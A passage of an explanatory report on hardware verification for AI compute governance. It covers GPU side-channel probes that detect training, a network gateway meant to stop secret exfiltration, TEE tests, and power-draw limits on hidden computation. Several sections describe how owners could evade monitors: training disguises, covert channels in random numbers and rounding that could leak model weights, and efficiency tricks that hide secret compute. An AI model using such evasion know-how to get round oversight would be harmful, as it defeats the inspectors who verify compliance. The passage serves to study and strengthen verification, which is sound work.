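The figure of 98% or more somewhat overstates the detector's performance. Although the detector was not given the hardest disguise in advance, Gargiulo and Kulp had seen it and designed the rule to catch it. They also chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their ordinary traces, but it did cause some when they set the threshold on part of those traces and tested it on the rest. They did not test the rule against an opponent who knew about it.

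Disguises also slow the owner's training. Training speed fell by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. If speed fell by 60%, a run that should take 100 days would take 250. That might deter a company racing its competitors, but probably not a government that wanted the model badly enough.

The probe seems to do better than telemetry in the hardest case, where Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 42.6%. But Rahman and Tajdari's opponent had studied the classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp don't describe their opponent as having studied the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp also give the telemetry classifier's average against unfamiliar disguises as 98.2%, but that is its accuracy on the whole dataset. The average against unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%.

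The main limit is that every trace came from a single H200. Rahman and Tajdari's results across nine types of GPU make it more likely that the method would work on other GPUs, but nobody has tested the probe on a second chip. The inference traces also cover only the processing of blocks of text. The GPU never generated any text, though generating answers is a large part of a chatbot's work and uses the hardware differently.

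Each training trace also conveniently contained at least one complete optimizer update. If a large run updated its weights every 20 seconds, about three-quarters of five-second recordings would miss the update, so an inspector would have to record for longer.

Physical access is a bigger obstacle for an international agreement. Somebody has to install the probe inside the data centre and make sure the owner doesn't move it or interfere with its signal. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring and tamper-resistant hardware for the probe. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would also need 100,000 probes, unless inspectors checked a random sample or one probe could cover a whole server, which they didn't test.

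They posted the study in September 2026 as a preprint that lists no conference or journal. They also released all 1,610 traces, so a side-channel laboratory could start looking for better disguises without buying a GPU.

### The fellowship and the instrumented GPU

Gargiulo had support from Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London. Each fellow works on a project with an outside mentor, whom they meet weekly. Past fellows have included first-year undergraduates, people with doctorates, and professionals without a degree. According to Pivotal Research's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months.

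Under the 2026 terms, a senior fellow received £8,000, up to £2,000 for housing, and money for computing, which was at least £2,500 in one round. That comes to about £12,500 for nine weeks, before travel, meals, staff and office space. The joint Worcester and Amherst grant was $233,000, but it had to support two research groups.

Gargiulo and Kulp made all their recordings on the H200 in Side Channel Cloud, a service in which Amodo Design hosts GPUs fitted with measuring equipment. Nine weeks is barely enough time to buy a data-centre GPU, attach sensors and get them working, but Amodo, which received the largest grant in the flexHEG round, had already done this.

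MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, a call for fellows, describes a similar arrangement. An oscilloscope records the GPU's power supply, and an electromagnetic probe sits near the chip. The fellow runs an AI model and reads the sensors from the same notebook, a document that combines code with its results, which makes it easy to match a change in the signal to the operation that caused it. Applicants didn't need hardware experience, but they did need to know basic electronics and to have trained or fine-tuned a language model.

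Amodo Design also does some of the work of turning policy concerns into engineering problems, which the open-problems agenda left to its readers. According to its job advertisement *Field Specialist*, new staff start with a scenario in which AI goes badly and look for a point where someone could intervene. They turn that into a claim about an AI system, then into an engineering problem, a specification and a work plan. For instance, the claim "nobody is training a model on these chips" might lead to a specification for a sensor that detects a weight update within one minute and raises at most one false alarm a year. An engineer can start work on that specification without having read much about AI policy.

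In *AI Verification*, Amodo Design says it is developing proofs of concept and prototypes of complete verification systems. The company wants to make sure that somebody builds the final systems, but doesn't insist on doing so itself. It has also published a first test of memory wiping. MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites the test and includes memory wiping among its defences against evasion.

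### Kulp's path from RAND to the laboratory

Gabriel Kulp has taken part in several of the efforts to bring hardware security into AI governance. He led the team behind RAND's 2024 report and, as a doctoral student at Oregon State, co-wrote O'Gara and colleagues' 2025 paper on HEMs with Immler and other academics. By then he had seen the problem from the regulator's side and worked with specialists who knew how to attack the proposed solutions.

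He then moved from writing proposals to testing them. According to a biography from MATS, the AI safety fellowship, he worked with RAND to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure. He now directs Intelligence Security Laboratories (ISL), a nonprofit that works to protect the most sensitive AI data centres, according to MATS's *ISL*.

Kulp also trains others to do this work. MATS lists three papers by his earlier fellows, including the H200 study. Another, which he wrote with Amir Nuriyev, concerns "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Someone who can observe which parts the model uses can work out much of the text. This is a problem for inspectors, because a sensor installed to detect training might also let a foreign government read users' conversations. The third is about keeping logs for verification without leaking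 data.

Each fellow in Kulp's current programme gets half an hour of individual meetings a week, so one experienced person can supervise several projects at once. This is quicker than persuading several professors to change fields, but it relies heavily on one mentor and one supplier of equipment. Neither detection study has been through full review at a hardware-security venue. Reviewers there would probably ask for tests on more than one H200 and against opponents who know how the detector works.

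The fellowship route also suits some problems much better than others. A physicist or machine-learning researcher can learn to use a current probe in a few weeks, but protecting the telemetry from the GPU's owner means changing the GPU's firmware or circuits, which requires specialist experience and probably Nvidia's cooperation.

### Oxford's plan to fingerprint network traffic

In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a proposal by Naci Cankaya and colleagues to monitor the cables between a data centre and the outside world rather than the GPU. Cankaya was affiliated with both the MATS fellowship and the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab.

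Their Secure Gateway Device would send hashes of this traffic to the inspector, and a separate, secure facility would check them by repeating some of the owner's declared work. An owner could still run a secret program inside the data centre, but the design is meant to stop the results from getting out.

A passive optical splitter sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre, so the owner can check that the inspector receives only hashes. The splitter has no software to corrupt, and the owner can't use it to change what the inspector sees, so the owner and inspector don't have to agree on a processor they both trust.

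Network messages also contain random numbers, which an owner could choose so that they carry a hidden message. The device replaces them with numbers that both sides generate together. Suppose the owner commits to 1011 and the inspector to 0110 before either sees the other's choice. The device compares them digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. If either side chose at random, the result is random, and neither side could have controlled it. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a signal.

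The inspector also poses a risk to the owner. Hashes can't be reversed, but an inspector could hash likely phrases and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a specialised chip can try 200 trillion phrases a second and that each token has about 1,000 plausible successors. A six-token phrase would then take at most 83 minutes to find, while a ten-token phrase could take more than 100 million years, so the researchers recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message.

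Storage looks affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year if every token travelled in its own 200-byte message. The owner would have to keep all this data for later checks, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would cost less than 1% as much as such a data centre, and sending several tokens in each message would cut that cost considerably.

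The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers, where an owner could use small rounding differences to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya tries to close this gap in a prize-winning paper on reproducing a GPU's rounding exactly.

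The plan also fails if the data centre has another way to communicate, such as radio or signals in its power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* concludes that component costs don't rule out limiting such channels to around kilobits per second for each rack or group of racks. At one kilobit per second, a single rack would need about 250 years to leak a one-terabyte model. But 1,000 racks that each leaked a different part could finish in about three months, so the limit for the whole building matters more than the limit for each rack.

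The Oxford proposal, which also appeared at the ICML workshop in Seoul, has not been tested in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A single 100-gigabit link, common at the edge of a data centre, carries more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built some of the parts to run at that speed, and the team thinks a few engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. The team also wants specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the design.

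## Relevant hardware-security research that no governance effort commissioned

In 2025 and 2026, university and company researchers did some of the research that AI governance needs without any known link to a governance funder or workshop. They monitored GPUs through side channels, reconstructed neural networks from a GPU's emissions and tested Nvidia's confidential computing. Their papers give a rough baseline for judging the recruitment efforts. These few examples show what the field is able and willing to study without being recruited, but not how often it does so.

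### Checking that a GPU ran the right program

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell whether an attacker has interfered with a program on a GPU. The team, from Binghamton University and the University of California, Riverside, ran trusted programs and recorded the GPU's performance counters, which track quantities such as the number of instructions executed and the amount of memory read. A later run of the same program should produce a similar pattern.

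One long recording makes a poor reference because a GPU runs thousands of threads in a varying order and other programs add noise. The team therefore split each run into short segments and marked the boundaries with bursts of an unusual operation that shows up in the counters. A segment matches its reference if their correlation is above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The system raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row.

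In tests on two Nvidia GPUs against four known kinds of attack, the system caught 95% to 100% of attacks on average, with false alarms in 2% to 9% of normal runs. The worst result, for a very short sorting program, was 87% detection with 25% false alarms, because the program finished before the counters had taken enough readings.

Almusaddar and colleagues also designed an on-chip version that would compare the counters with the reference as the program ran and stop the program if they differed too much. In a simulation of an older and much smaller GPU, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average and added 0.03% to the chip's area. The design is close to a HEM because it combines a meter with a circuit that can halt the work.

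But the design assumes that the attacker is a remote user without special privileges and that the counters can be trusted completely. It also needs a recording of every permitted program. AI companies change their training code constantly, so a regulator would have to keep approving new recordings. An owner who could load their own recordings would add one for forbidden training.

*ShadowScope*, a preprint by Almusaddar and colleagues, classifies a GPU's work from side-channel signals and includes measurements. It doesn't mention AI governance or name a funder. Gargiulo and Kulp, who also classified a GPU's work from such signals, didn't cite it a year later.

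### Reading a neural network from the next room

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method for working out a neural network's architecture, meaning the type, order and size of its layers, from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at distances of up to 6 metres. The researchers trained a machine-learning system to recognise layers in the signal and tested it on five high-end consumer GPUs, using 141,000 runs in all. It identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%.

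The paper appeared at NDSS and is one of ten best-paper winners listed by the NDSS Symposium (2026). Samsung and China's National Natural Science Foundation funded the work. Xiao and colleagues present the paper as a warning about theft, because an attacker who knows a model's architecture can fool or copy the model more easily. Jun Han, one of the senior authors, told Nanowerk (2026) that critical AI infrastructure needs security covering both hardware and software.

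The same result could help an inspector. A sensor that works through a wall might need no access to the server, and telling training from inference takes less detail than reconstructing every layer. However, Xiao and colleagues tested only finished models running on one GPU at a time. They left servers with several GPUs for future work and suggested using several antennas to separate the signals. A data centre would have thousands of GPUs emitting signals at once.

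As defences, they suggest drowning out the signal with radio noise or running dummy models alongside the real one to disguise it. These are sensible precautions for a company worried about spies, but in governance, an owner under inspection could use both to cheat.

The governance researchers Gargiulo and Kulp cite this paper among attacks that recover a model's architecture. They also cite earlier defensive uses of the same physics, including a 2015 DARPA programme and a 2023 system by Xiao and others that detects GPUs hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. Xiao and colleagues cite the 2019 electromagnetic study by Bhasin and Picek, two of the academics who co-wrote the 2025 paper on HEMs.

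A University of Toronto team found a graphics-card vulnerability that can let an attacker take over the whole computer. The team's paper was one of 13 to receive a Distinguished Paper Award at IEEE S&P in 2026, according to the university's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026). Doctoral students therefore have good career reasons to work on GPU security even without encouragement from a governance funder.

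### Testing Nvidia's confidential computing

The open-problems agenda had called for independent tests of TEEs on AI accelerators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports one such test, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. The US National Science Foundation partly supported the Ohio State authors. The paper's main text doesn't mention AI governance.

Much of the work was finding out how the system operates. Nvidia publishes only an overview, so the team pieced together the rest from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's software and the messages between the computer and the GPU.

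The team then measured how much of the GPU an untrusted host computer could still see. A program tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. With the protection off, about 333,000 of them (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did. Nobody outside Nvidia knows what all of those 1,042 do, and the team asked the company to explain them.

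The researchers also examined six routes that data takes between the main processor and the GPU. They found that the protection covers most commands and bulk data but leaves some metadata, timing and coordination signals exposed. They could not reach a conclusion about the route that carries users' data and model weights because of closed software.

The attacker in this study is closer to the one that worries governance researchers, because it controls the host computer and can remove the GPU. But the study assumes that the cloud customer, who runs programs inside the protected area, is trustworthy. Under an AI agreement, a developer with its own data centre would be both the customer and the host. The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurements of components such as firmware and settings. An inspector could use it to confirm that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not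 to learn whether it is training a forbidden model.

The study also excludes attackers who open the chip's package, on the grounds that this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer choosing a provider, but a government with thousands of chips might accept losing a few while attempting it.

The team presented the paper at MLSys 2026, a peer-reviewed conference on machine-learning systems. The team's server had eight H100s, but the set-up could protect only one at a time. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost, Nvidia's newer B100 encrypts its memory and its direct links to other GPUs, which the H100 does not. When the study was written, no cloud provider offered the B100 with these protections switched on, so outsiders couldn't measure their overhead.

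### What the field asks for

The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), the leading conference on chip design, has had a security subcommittee since 2024. In May 2025 ten of its reviewers, including Ingrid Verbauwhede, published advice to authors, *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)* (Banerjee, Juvekar et al., 2025). They wrote that most accepted papers had covered encryption hardware, random-number generators, PUFs, and defences against side-channel and fault attacks, and they wanted more variety. Their list of welcome topics includes defences for machine-learning accelerators, secure enclaves (a kind of TEE), secure boot, and the security of large clusters in data centres.

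Someone designing a HEM could submit work on any of these. But the reviewers warn that papers on a "very narrow and niche application will be ignored", and they might well consider an export licence for AI chips niche. The same circuit might fare better if the paper introduced it as a usage meter that the chip's owner can't reset, which would interest any company that rents out hardware.

The reviewers also expect the main results to come from measurements on real chips. Few governance groups can afford to make a chip, but the reviewers encourage chip designers to team up with attack specialists. They also welcome chip versions of techniques already published in the CHES journal, which would suit Tajik's impedance sensors, so far tested only on FPGAs.

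Banerjee and colleagues' standards for tamper and glitch sensors would improve many governance proposals. They suggest assuming an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, to show that a sensor covers the worst case. Rahman and Tajdari treated that kind of opponent as a disaster scenario for their training detector. Banerjee and colleagues also note that an attacker may set off a sensor on purpose to stop the device from working. An enclosure that erases an AI chip's keys would give a saboteur the same opportunity.

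NIST, the US standards agency, held a hardware-security workshop in January 2026. Two years earlier, CNAS had wanted NIST to lead a working group on governance features for chips. The workshop brought together many of the right experts, but its purpose was to secure chips and their supply chains from design to disposal. Three of the five organisers were academics, and the speakers came from government and from companies such as Intel, Micron and Synopsys. NIST's published agenda includes a talk on hardware attacks on AI inference chips, but no speaker from an AI governance organisation.

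NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) reports that participants agreed on five priorities, including common standards with guidance for AI hardware, attestation throughout a chip's life, and economic incentives such as purchasing requirements. The AI hardware guidance could eventually help fill the gap in tamper-protection standards that Earendil's project addressed.

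The two fields' wish lists overlap in some places and not in others:

| Subject | ISSCC reviewers and NIST workshop | Governance agendas |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Attacks on them and defences against those attacks | Independent tests of their TEEs |
| Attestation | Evidence of a chip's identity, origin and state | Also evidence of what the chip computed |
| Data centres | Security of clusters with many machines | Proof of how many chips work together |
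| Tampering | Sensors for glitches and lasers | Enclosures for hot, high-power chips |
| Limits on use | Access controls suited to each stage of a chip's life | Licences, meters and location checks that bind the owner |

The last row shows the largest gap, because the reviewers and workshop participants mostly want to protect a chip for its owner or user.

### When the owner is the adversary

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that most existing models of GPU power were fitted under cooperative conditions and predict power draw from a known workload. An inspector has to infer the workload from the power draw, while the owner tries to mislead the inspector. Kimpson and Graham are affiliated with the MATS fellowship, so this study belongs to the governance side.

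The researchers asked how much secret computing an owner could hide from a perfect power meter outside the chip. The energy used for computing is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation. The owner can change the energy per operation by choosing the data, number format, voltage and clock speed, and the meter can't separate that change from a change in the number of operations.

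Suppose a GPU can do 100 units of work in a day and the owner declares 50. Depending on the settings, a declared unit takes between 1 and 1.4 kilojoules, so the inspector has to accept any total up to 70 kilojoules. If the owner uses the most efficient settings, the declared work takes only 50 kilojoules, which leaves 20 for secret work. If secret work in a simpler number format takes 0.5 kilojoules a unit, the owner can hide 40 units, or 40% of the GPU's capacity. The secret work also fits into the half of the day that the declared work leaves free. Uncertainty about idle power and other overheads would allow the owner to hide a little more.

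On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated an upper limit on secret work of 116% of the GPU's declared capacity, which can exceed 100% because the secret work may use a faster number format. The limit combines the values most favourable to the owner, and a single real schedule might not achieve them all, but they found a schedule that hides at least 41%. Giving the inspector extra powers, such as repeating the declared work under the same operating conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9% in the strictest case. If that figure held for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the owner could still hide the work of up to 5,900 of them.

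An ordinary side-channel study doesn't need this calculation, because the person being watched usually doesn't know about the sensor. But the techniques and equipment are much the same, and leading conferences already reward work on GPUs, so another good paper on GPU side channels would be weak evidence that recruitment had worked.

A change in a group's research question would be better evidence. For example, a group that tests TEEs might start asking whether a developer can misreport its own training. The Worcester and Amherst preprint shows such a change, since Tajik's group moved from tamper detection to timing probes for cases where the owner may be cheating. The group might have taken up that question without a grant, but nothing in the ISSCC list or the NIST priorities would have led it to do so.
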